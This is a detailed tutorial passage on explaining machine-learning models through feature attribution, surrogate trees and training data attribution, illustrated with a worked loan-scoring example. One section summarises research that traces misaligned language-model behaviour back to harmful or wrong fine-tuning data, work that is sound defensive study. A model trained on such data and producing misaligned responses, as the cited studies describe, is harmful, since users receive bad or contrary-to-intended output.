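# Post-hoc explanation of machine-learning models: feature attribution, decision-tree surrogates and influential training examples

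## What the three families explain, and how to choose between them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. People want these explanations because many models that score loans, read scans or write text combine so many numbers that nobody can trace an output back through them. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. Surrogate methods fit a small decision tree or a set of rules to the model's outputs. Training data attribution looks for the training examples that contributed most to an output.

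### A loan model small enough to check

A model, in this sense, is a function. It takes a description of a case and returns a number or a category. The entries in the description are its features. Suppose a bank describes each applicant by three features, each either 0 or 1: high income, low debt and homeowner. The bank's model computes

score = 20 + 30 × (high income) + 10 × (low debt) + 20 × (high income and low debt)

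and the bank approves anyone who scores 60 or more. Homeowner does not appear in the formula, so the model never uses it. Four scores are possible.

| High income | Low debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 80 | Approve |

Half the applicants have high income and half have low debt, independently of income, so each row describes a quarter of them. All the high earners own homes, and none of the low earners do. Homeownership therefore predicts the score well even though the formula doesn't use it, and an explanation that gives it a role reflects this correlation in the population. Low debt adds 10 points to a low earner's score and 30 to a high earner's, so its effect depends on the applicant's income.

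The numbers 20, 30, 10 and 20 are the model's parameters. They are given here, but normally a training procedure finds them from examples. Each example is a past case with its features and a label, which is the right answer for that case. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the loss on an example as the difference between the model's prediction and the label, and a common version squares that difference. If a past applicant with high income and low debt had a label of 90, the model's prediction of 80 would give a squared loss of 100.

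A gradient is a rate of change. If the base score of 20 rises slightly, the loss on that past applicant falls at a rate of 20 per point. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, makes small adjustments of this kind to all the parameters until the loss stops falling. Training therefore uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, which is easy to confuse with the gradient used in feature attribution. That one is taken with respect to the input, while the parameters stay fixed. If high income could slide from 0 to 1, the score would rise at a rate of 30 for an applicant with high debt and 50 for one with low debt.

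*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a decision tree as a graph whose internal nodes test features and whose leaves carry the outcomes, so that each path from the root to a leaf reads as an if-then rule. The bank's decisions fit in a tree with two tests. The first is whether income is high, and if it isn't, the bank refuses. If income is high, the second test is whether debt is low, and the bank approves if it is and refuses if it isn't.

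### One output or all of them

The loan formula is useful here because anyone can read it and check an explanation against it. In practice the model is usually a black box, meaning the person explaining it can send it inputs and see its outputs, but its inner workings are unreadable or unavailable.

A local explanation of a black-box model covers one output, such as why an applicant scored 50. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while a customer asking about a credit decision needs a local one.

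Many local explanations do not necessarily add up to a global one. An auditor who saw explanations only for low earners would conclude that low debt is worth 10 points, and would miss the 20-point bonus that it also brings to high earners. It is easier to get a local explanation from a global tree, because the path that one applicant takes through the tree is itself a local explanation, though only as good as the tree.

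### Three questions about one refusal

Take an applicant with high income, high debt and a house, who scores 50 and gets a refusal.

Feature attribution shows which parts of an input mattered by giving each feature a number. Compared with an applicant who has neither advantage and scores 20, the refused applicant scores 30 points higher, and the method attributes all 30 to income. Compared with an approved applicant who scores 80, the same person scores 30 points lower, and the method attributes all 30 to debt. Both accounts are correct, but they use different baselines, the reference inputs against which a method measures each feature's contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every feature-attribution method relies on assumptions of this sort, and they ask researchers to report them along with the scores. They also warn against reading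 the scores as causal effects, because that requires further assumptions about how the data arise, which studies rarely state.

Many feature-attribution methods require only the ability to query the model. Examples include LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and the usual estimates of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. Gradient methods are faster, but they require the model's parameters and work only on models whose output changes smoothly with the input.

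A surrogate gives a simple rule that the model roughly follows, along with the rule's fidelity, the share of cases in which the rule and the model agree. Methods such as TREPAN grow a decision tree from the model's outputs for queried inputs. For the loan model, the two-test tree above matches every decision, but so does a tree that tests homeownership instead of income, as long as the comparison includes only people who exist in the population.

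To tell the two trees apart, someone has to invent an applicant, such as a high earner who rents, and submit it to the model. The model gives this applicant the same score as a high earner who owns a home. With only a file of past decisions, no method could determine whether the model in this example uses income or homeownership, so it matters a great deal whether the explainer can query the model freely. Guidotti and colleagues raised this question in their survey, along with whether the explainer knows all the features the model uses, but set both aside because the literature had too little on them.

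Training data attribution is used to find the training examples that made the model respond as it did. The loan formula came without training data, so suppose the bank had fitted its parameters to past loans. The aim would then be to find the past loans that held this applicant's score down to 50. The most direct procedure is to remove one loan, retrain the model and compare the applicant's scores. The difference is that loan's leave-one-out effect. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that readers usually take the sign of an attribution score like this to show whether an example reinforces or opposes the behaviour, and the size to show how strongly.

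Methods that identify influential training examples require the most access. They always need the training data, plus either the means to retrain the model, perhaps many times, or its parameters and gradients. Influence functions use the parameters and gradients to estimate leave-one-out effects without retraining, and some other methods also need copies of the model saved during training. A bank that licenses its scoring model from a vendor may have none of this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that providers can be reluctant to explain how their models work or were trained. The bank can still compute feature attributions and fit a surrogate if the vendor lets it send enough queries.

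The three families support different kinds of claims, and one cannot substitute for another. Feature attribution supports a claim about the finished model at one input, relative to a baseline. A surrogate supports a claim about how often a rule matches the model over some set of inputs. Training data attribution supports a claim about the model that training would have produced from different data.

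*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) argues for combining feature attribution with training data attribution. For a picture of a zebra, feature attribution can highlight the stripes without indicating whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from unrelated patterns in its training images. Training data attribution can identify an influential training image without showing which region of it mattered.

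### The same three techniques underneath

Feature attribution and training data attribution developed in separate research communities. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that the two methods differ mainly in what they attribute an output to, and that both use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation.

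Perturbation means changing something and measuring the effect. Occlusion, an early method for images, covers part of a picture with a grey square and records the change in the prediction. Leave-one-out removes an example from the training set, retrains the model and records the same change. Both methods change one thing at a time, so they miss effects that depend on a combination, like the loan model's bonus. For both features and training examples, researchers have addressed this by using Shapley values, which average an item's contribution over all the groups it could join. This takes far more computation for training examples, because leaving out a feature takes only one or a few queries, while leaving out an example takes a whole training run, and *n* examples form 2ⁿ possible subsets.

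Gradient methods measure sensitivity directly, so they avoid the repeated changes. For features, they use the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For training data, the simplest methods compute two gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters, one for a training example and one for the case under study, and compare their directions. If they line up, a training step that reduces the loss on the example also reduces it on the case. Integrated Gradients adds up input gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Similarly, TracIn adds up the products of training and test gradients along the path the parameters took during training.

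Linear approximation fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour and uses the weights as scores. LIME switches features on and off, queries the model each time and fits the sum to the outputs. Datamodels instead switches training examples on and off, by training the model on many subsets of its data, and then fits the same kind of sum.

The unity has a mathematical basis for feature attribution. Zhang and colleagues draw on a 2022 proof by Tessa Han and others that eight well-known methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear model to the black box near one input. The methods differ only in the definition of "near" and the measure of error. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that a comparable result holds for training data. They also concede that their scheme leaves out some methods, including nonlinear surrogates. A surrogate tree is therefore related to the third technique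 but falls outside the scheme. It also approximates the model, but it uses tests instead of weights and usually covers the whole range of inputs.

Methods that score features and methods that score training examples use some of the same techniques, so they have some of the same faults. Random sampling, random training runs and hand-picked settings can change either kind of score from one run to the next, so it makes sense to rerun the method before relying on its scores. Considering the fields together is therefore useful to someone producing an explanation. Some researchers would rather keep them apart because each has its own aims and natural comparisons, which is a fair point about research programmes.

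### Readable models and internal components

One of two alternatives to post-hoc explanation is to build a model that people can read in the first place. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems and generalized additive models (sums of one curve per feature) as examples. They stress that many different models often predict almost equally well on the same task, so a readable one may lose little or no accuracy. Post-hoc methods matter most where no readable model is good enough, or where a black box is already in use and somebody has to account for it.

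The other approach, mechanistic interpretability, studies the network's internal components. Researchers change the activity of a neuron or layer and measure the effect on the output, which requires full access to the model. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a third kind of attribution that uses the same techniques as the other two. In their example, feature attribution might show no reliance on a sensitive feature in a given prediction, while studying the components reveals a set of neurons that encode a biased pattern.

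### Matching the family to the task

Feature attribution is the natural starting point for explaining a single refusal, as long as the baseline is stated. A customer may be better served by a counterfactual, which states the smallest change that would have altered the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest counterfactuals for laypeople. In the loan example, the customer would be told that the score would have been 80 with low debt. An auditor of the whole model needs a rule that covers everyone, so a surrogate is a better fit.

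Mislabelled examples are the easier kind of bad training data to find, because influence functions tend to rank outliers and wrong labels near the top. That ranking is useful when looking for errors but unhelpful when explaining a single output. Attribution can also work very well for harmful data if a few bad examples are mixed with many good ones. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test that fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing model further) on 250 harmful examples mixed with 4,750 clean ones. The paper's method then traced harmful responses back to the training data and identified the harmful examples with nearly 100% precision.

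But finding bad examples is different from finding the examples that caused a behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its responses to a broader set of test questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or otherwise contrary to what its developers intended. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. So the influence scores reflected real differences between examples that were all bad, although removing the most influential ones lowered the rate by only about five percentage points.

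The same researchers then mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard, an off-the-shelf classifier of harmful text, ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for the influence scores. The classifier is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to remove the bad advice.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting it covers, but that training on only the top-scoring 10–20% could make a model worse than training on the full mixture. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, found that no method won on every task and that simple baselines sometimes did well enough, so a simple, low-compute method is worth trying first.

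| Task | Where to start | Access needed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one refusal | Feature attribution | Queries; parameters as well for gradient methods | How far each feature moved this score from a stated baseline |
| Audit a whole model | Surrogate tree or rule set | Many queries, ideally on freely chosen inputs | A rule, and how often the model agrees with it |
| Find mislabelled training examples | Training data attribution | Training data, plus gradients or retraining | A shortlist for a person to check |
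| Find training data behind a harmful behaviour | A content classifier, then training data attribution | Training data, plus gradients or retraining | A ranking to test by removing examples and retraining |

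## Scoring features by changing the input

Perturbation methods differ in how much they change at once. Occlusion changes one feature of one input, permutation importance changes one feature across a whole dataset, and LIME changes many features of one input in random combinations.

### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion first records the model's output for the original input. It then replaces one feature with a stand-in value, queries the model again and records the drop in output. It restores that feature and repeats the procedure with the next one.

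The loan applicant with high income, low debt and a house scores 80. Suppose occlusion removes a feature by setting it to 0. Without high income the score is 30, a drop of 50. Without low debt it is 50, a drop of 30. Removing the house changes nothing. The drops add up to 80, although the applicant scores only 60 points more than someone with none of the three advantages. The extra 20 points come from the bonus for having both high income and low debt. Removing either one removes the whole bonus, so occlusion counts it twice.

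Occlusion can also miss a feature altogether. If the bank approved anyone with a high income or low debt, this applicant, who has both, would still be approved after losing either one, so both features would score zero.

The method became well known through its use on images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier recognized objects or only their surroundings. They slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top label became "tennis ball".

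The user has to choose the square's size and what fills it. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper mainly about a gradient method, compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and uses 35 as a good trade-off between a sharp map and a smooth one. A grey square can look like a new object. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels to reduce this risk.

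### Shuffling a feature across the dataset

Permutation importance gives a global score. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, but it works for any model. It requires a dataset with labels:

1. Compute the model's average loss on the dataset.
2. Shuffle one feature's column, so that each case receives the value of a randomly chosen case, and leave the other columns alone.
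3. Compute the average loss again. The increase is the feature's importance.

Suppose the labels in the loan data equal the model's scores, so the mean squared error starts at 0. Shuffling income gives half the applicants a value different from their own. Their scores change by 30 points if their debt is high and by 50 if it is low. The squares of these changes, 900 and 2,500, average 1,700, and since only half the applicants are affected, the mean squared error rises by 850. Shuffling debt changes scores by 10 or 30 points, which raises the error by 250 by the same calculation, and shuffling homeownership doesn't raise it at all.

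Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the loss after scrambling by the loss before it, instead of subtracting. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss. If random noise with a variance of 100 affected the loan labels, the loss before scrambling would be 100, and the ratios would be 9.5 for income, 3.5 for debt and 1 for homeownership.

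These scores describe one model, and another model that predicts equally well may have quite different feature scores. The bank could replace income with homeownership in its formula without changing any existing applicant's score, but homeownership would then have the 850 instead of income. Fisher and colleagues therefore compute the range of a feature's importance across all the models in a class that predict almost equally well. They applied this method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending in the United States, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in its scores.

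Importance scores can also mislead when the model is poor. According to *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, a feature that matters little to a bad model could be very important to a good one. It makes sense to check the model's accuracy on held-out data before shuffling, and to repeat the shuffle several times to see how much the scores vary.

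### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with this procedure:

1. Divide the input into units that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of an image. A list of 1s and 0s records which units are present.
2. Create many altered versions of the input by switching off random sets of units.
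3. Query the model on each version.
4. Give each version a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Select a few units and fit a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs. The coefficients are the units' scores.

As a formula, the explanation of an input *x* is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here *f* is the black box, *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models, and πₓ is the closeness weight. *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* near *x*, and Ω penalizes complexity. For linear explanations,

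L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered inputs *z*, and *z′* is the list of 1s and 0s for each *z*. *D* is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω allows at most *K* non-zero coefficients. Finding the best *K* units exactly is too slow, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

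With homeownership held fixed, the loan applicant scores 20 with neither high income nor low debt, 30 with low debt alone, 50 with high income alone and 80 with both. If these four combinations are weighted equally, the best-fitting weighted sum is 15 + 40 × (high income) + 20 × (low debt). It misses each score by 5 points because it has no term for the bonus for having both.

Now let each changed feature multiply a version's weight by 0.25. This corresponds to a kernel width of about 0.85 if the squared distance is the number of changed features. The coefficients become 46 and 26. The fit now misses the applicant's own score by only 0.8 points, but it misses the score of someone with neither advantage by 12.8. As the width shrinks further, the coefficients approach 50 and 30, the same numbers that occlusion gives. (Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of fit with weights chosen to produce Shapley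 values.)

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models they could interpret directly. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words to classify any book or DVD review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often doesn't affect the prediction.

They also used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one post showed a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy alone, because it gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

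### How wide the neighbourhood should be

The income coefficients of 40 and 46 in the loan example are both correct solutions to a weighted regression, and they differ only because of the kernel width. A LIME score is therefore incomplete without its kernel width. Sarpong and Commey list the distribution of perturbed inputs as one of the choices that define an attribution method, and this applies to occlusion as well as LIME.

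Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured how the width affects the fit on five tabular datasets and three kinds of model. LIME's default width is ¾√n for *n* features, which they consider too large to be local. On the Wine dataset, which has 13 features, LIME's typical error in reproducing a naive Bayes classifier's probabilities was 0.009 at a width of 0.1 and 0.652 at the default. Since probabilities range from 0 to 1, an error of 0.652 makes the explanation practically worthless.

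A narrow width does not guarantee a small error either. On the liver-patient data, the error for the same kind of classifier was 0.449 at a width of 0.3 and 0.023 at a width of 4. A small error at a tiny width can also be uninformative, because the output of many models hardly changes over a tiny region.

It therefore helps to also report R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the fit reproduces. An R² of 1 means the fit is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always predicting the average. The equal-weight loan fit has an R² of 0.95. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use R² for this purpose in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* and point out that it can be negative, when the fit is worse than that constant prediction.

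Shrestha and colleagues propose a variant of LIME called HF-LIME. It draws its samples from a ball around the input, whereas LIME samples more widely and gives distant points less weight. It also fits a piecewise-linear surrogate instead of a linear one. Across the tests, HF-LIME's average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way as HF-LIME but keeps the linear fit, reduced the error by 47%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the sampling. On the Credit dataset, at the default width and with a random forest, the error was 0.320 for LIME, 0.145 for LEMON and 0.090 for HF-LIME.

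However, LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME for a neural network on the breast-cancer data at the default width. The bends also make HF-LIME's result harder to read than one coefficient per feature. LIME variants that fit trees are harder to read too, though in a different way.

### Units, samples and runs that disagree

LIME chooses its altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the closeness weights made the method fairly robust to this, but the later *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. *ABLE* (2025) requires a useful explanation to remain stable when the random seed changes. Users can check for this by running LIME several times with different seeds and comparing the rankings.

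The number of units largely determines how many samples LIME needs. Two loan features have only four combinations, so LIME can fit to all of them without random sampling, but twenty units have more than a million combinations. Samples also take time, and in 2016 one explanation of Google's Inception image classifier took around ten minutes.

For images, the number of units depends on how software divides the picture. The usual units are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of dividing scanned invoices, budgets and forms from RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of document images. They reran LIME with different random samples and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical.

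| Units | Agreement between runs | Local fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

More samples improved agreement between runs, but images cut into many pieces needed far more samples. Agreement is also a poor guide to fit. In the table, SLIC was much more repeatable than Quickshift, but its linear fit was worse. Even with text boxes, the linear fit reproduced only a little over half of the variation in the classifier's outputs.

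The choice of units can hide a feature the model relies on. Many RVL-CDIP documents carry identification codes that give away their category, and classifiers learn to use them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 images and found that LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC patches, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The patches had merged the small code with the background around it.

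Tabular data doesn't have the cutting problem, but the explanations still vary. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores the stability of explanations, penalizing changes among the top-ranked features most. For random forests, LIME scored 0.829 on telecom customers, 0.791 on German credit applicants and 0.745 on staff attrition. These scores were lower than those of SHAP, a family of Shapley methods.

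Several variants are designed to improve stability. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list DLIME, which replaces random sampling with a deterministic procedure based on clusters but may miss subtle patterns in the model. They also list OptiLIME, which searches for a kernel width that balances fit against stability but needs a lot of computation. A deterministic method will always pass the rerun test, so its local fit needs a separate check.

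### Inputs that never occur

High income and homeownership always go together in the loan population. Removing high income from the applicant therefore creates a low earner who owns a house, and shuffling homeownership gives half the dataset a combination of income and homeownership that never occurs in the population. The loan formula gives sensible scores for these combinations, but a trained model may not, because nothing in its training data constrained those scores.

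Suppose training had produced a formula that takes the original score, adds 100 points for high income and subtracts 100 for owning a home. Every real applicant would get the same score as before. But removing the applicant's house would raise the score from 80 to 180, and the permutation importance of homeownership would rise from 0 to 5,000.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that this problem makes permutation scores misleading whenever features depend on each other and the model is flexible. Their example is a model that includes sex and pregnancy status, where shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men. They simulated data from a known formula with ten features, two of them strongly correlated. In random forests and neural networks trained on this data, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above three features with the same true effect,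 and often above a feature with a larger one. In linear models, the ranking was correct. The random forests based their predictions for regions without training data on distant training cases, so shuffling changed the predictions too much.

One remedy is to remove the feature and retrain the model. Another is to restrict the shuffling. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. They work on a transformed scale that keeps the new values within the range of the data.

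Borgonovo and colleagues tested restricted shuffling on the 506-entry Boston Housing dataset, using a linear regression that included interactions between pairs of features. Under ordinary shuffling, the most important feature was the share of land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. That score is suspiciously high, since predicting the average price for every house would give a squared error of only about 84. Restricted shuffling reduced the score to 0.72, and property tax and highway access became the most important features. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. Borgonovo and colleagues recommend plotting the model's predictions before and after shuffling, because extrapolation shows up as values far outside the normal range.

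Restricted shuffling, however, measures what a feature adds once the others are known. In this population, shuffling income only among people with the same homeownership status would change nothing, so income would score 0 even though the formula uses it. Unrealistic inputs, such as the high earner who rents, are therefore useful for showing what a function depends on, but unsafe for measuring how much a feature matters to the people the function scores.

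For images, the equivalent problem is choosing what to put in place of a removed patch. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight fixed colours with LIME, including black and the patch's average colour. On a picture of a plaster, LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important patch with any of the eight. A fill can fail because its colour resembles the original, or because the patch's outline reveals what was there.

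Their variant, LILI, instead uses a generative model to fill the gap with a plausible background. At first the model sometimes restored the removed object from traces left at the edges, so they widened the gap by a few pixels. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, the altered images scored 6.7, compared with 30.5 for LIME's default fill. LILI's explanations also located the part of the picture that the classifier needed more accurately.

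But LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation instead of 4, and its runs agreed slightly less with each other (0.852 compared with 0.889). Lindl and colleagues suspect the agreement was lower partly because what LILI paints into a patch depends on which other patches are missing, whereas LIME always fills a patch with the same colour.

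## Dividing a prediction among features with Shapley values

Occlusion gave the loan applicant's features a total of 80 points, although there were only 60 to explain, because it twice counted the bonus for combining high income with low debt. Shapley values avoid this double counting. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution when the features are added one at a time, in every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a payoff together and have to divide it. In feature attribution, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for the baseline.

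### Averaging over every order

The applicant with high income, low debt and a house scores 80, and an all-zero baseline scores 20. Adding high income first raises the score from 20 to 50, and adding low debt then raises it to 80. Adding low debt first raises the score from 20 to 30, and adding high income then raises it to 80.

| Order | High income | Low debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
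| Debt, then income | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Average | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Homeownership changes nothing at whatever point it joins, so its Shapley value is 0.

For a general formula, let *v(S)* be the model's output when only the features in the group *S* are known. The rule *v* is the value function, and in this example it sets every unknown feature to zero. With *n* features in a set *N*, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

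φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The right-hand bracket is what feature *i* adds to the group *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For income, there are four possible groups: the empty group, the house alone, low debt alone, and both together. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and income adds 30, 30, 50 and 50 points to them, so the weighted average is again 40 points.

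Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the payoff has all of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the whole payoff.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every group get equal values.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two.

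In the loan formula, these properties determine a single division. Additivity allows each term to be divided separately. By the dummy property, the 30 points for high income go to income alone and the 10 points for low debt go to debt alone. The 20-point bonus needs both features, so by symmetry each gets 10, which brings income to 40 and debt to 20. Without symmetry, other divisions would be possible. For example, a rule that always added income before debt would have the other three properties but give each feature 30.

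Additivity is the hardest property to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that it suits models that are sums but can give odd results for others. In their example, a model multiplies independent features that each average zero. Shapley values divide the difference between the model's output and its average output equally among the features, however large or small each feature is. If two features have the values 100 and 0.01, their product is 1, and each gets 0.5.

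### SHAP and the cost of computing it

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several earlier uses of Shapley values together under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). A SHAP explanation consists of a base value and one score per feature, which add up to the model's output. LIME's explanations are also sums, but their total can differ from the model's output.

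Lundberg and Lee argue that Shapley values are the only scores of this form with three properties. The scores add up to the output, absent features get 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every group. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found an error in this argument. Lundberg and Lee had dropped symmetry as redundant, but a rule that adds features in one fixed order satisfies their three properties and gives different scores. Assuming symmetry fixes the error.

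Exact computation requires the value of every group, and *n* features form 2ⁿ groups. Three features form 8 groups and twenty form 1,048,576. If the value of each group is an average over 100 people, twenty features require about 105 million model queries for one explanation. Software therefore usually estimates the Shapley values or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model.

Permutation sampling is the simplest estimate:

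1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Add them in that order, and record how much *v* changes each time.
3. Repeat with new orders, and average the changes for each feature.

In the loan example with the all-zero baseline, income adds 30 points in half of the orders and 50 in the other half, so the standard deviation of its contribution is 10 points. An average over 100 random orders has a typical error of 1 point, and reducing that to 0.1 takes 10,000 orders. The features' estimates always add up to the right total because the changes within each order do.

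Kernel SHAP fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, as LIME does, but it gives each group *S* the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, which forces the fit to match both exactly. In the loan example, the coefficients *a* for income and *b* for debt must therefore add up to 60. The two one-feature groups have equal weights, so the best fit minimizes (30 − a)² + (10 − b)², and the solution is 40 and 20. LIME's equal-weight fit had the same coefficients but missed this applicant's score by 5 points.

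Unlike LIME, Kernel SHAP gives large weights to both nearly full and nearly empty groups. With 15 features, a group of 1 or 14 has about 1,700 times the weight of a group of 7. When there are too many groups to query them all, Kernel SHAP samples groups in proportion to these weights. Lundberg and Lee report that Kernel SHAP needs fewer queries than the earlier sampling method for similar accuracy.

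TreeSHAP works only on decision trees and ensembles of them, such as random forests. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows that it computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time, so the running time doesn't double with every extra feature. In its original form, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch wherever a tree tests a known feature. Where the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases in each. Suppose a tree reproduces the loan scores by testing income and then debt. With only low debt known, the algorithm averages the leaves for 30 and 80, which gives 55. For an ensemble that sums its trees' outputs, the algorithm adds each feature's Shapley values across the trees, because Shapley values are additive.

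The older Saabas method records how the average output changes at each test on the applicant's path through the tree, so it considers features only in the order the tree tests them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) shows that a feature's Saabas score can fall when a model comes to rely more on that feature.

*FastSHAP* (2021) does most of the computation in advance by training a second model to estimate Shapley values. That model then produces each explanation in a single pass. This is useful for large models and many explanations, but the scores also depend on how well the second model has learned.

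### What replaces an unknown feature

Many users compare an applicant with the population average, which is 45 for the loan model, instead of an all-zero baseline. The value function then needs a rule for averaging over the unknown features. Sarpong and Commey say that the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley method.

The marginal value function keeps the known features at the applicant's values and draws the others from the whole population, regardless of what is known:

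v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Here *R* is the set of unknown features, lower-case *x* is the applicant, and capital *X* is a random member of the population. The conditional value function averages only over people who share the applicant's known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Some papers call these the interventional and observational versions. They are identical when the features are independent, but income and home ownership are not independent in the loan population, where all high earners own homes and no low earners do.

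| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 45 |
| Income | 65 | 65 |
| Debt | 55 | 55 |
| House | 45 | 65 |
| Income and debt | 80 | 80 |
| Income and house | 65 | 65 |
| Debt and house | 55 | 80 |
| All three | 80 | 80 |

The columns differ only where the house is known and income isn't. The marginal version draws an income from the whole population, so the house makes no difference. The conditional version averages over homeowners, who all have high incomes.

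In the marginal version, income adds 20 points if it comes before debt and 25 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 22.5. Low debt adds 10 before income and 15 after, which gives 12.5, and the house gets 0. The conditional version requires all six orders:

| Order | Income | Debt | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, house | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Income, house, debt | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Debt, income, house | 25 | 10 | 0 |
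| Debt, house, income | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| House, income, debt | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| House, debt, income | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Average | 10.8 | 13.3 | 10.8 |

Before rounding, both sets of scores add up to 35, the difference between 80 and 45.

The marginal version measures how the formula responds to its inputs, and the formula doesn't use homeownership. The conditional version measures how much each fact about an applicant helps to predict the score. Homeownership is informative because someone who learns only that this applicant owns a home should raise their estimate of the score from 45 to 65.

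### The dispute over the two versions

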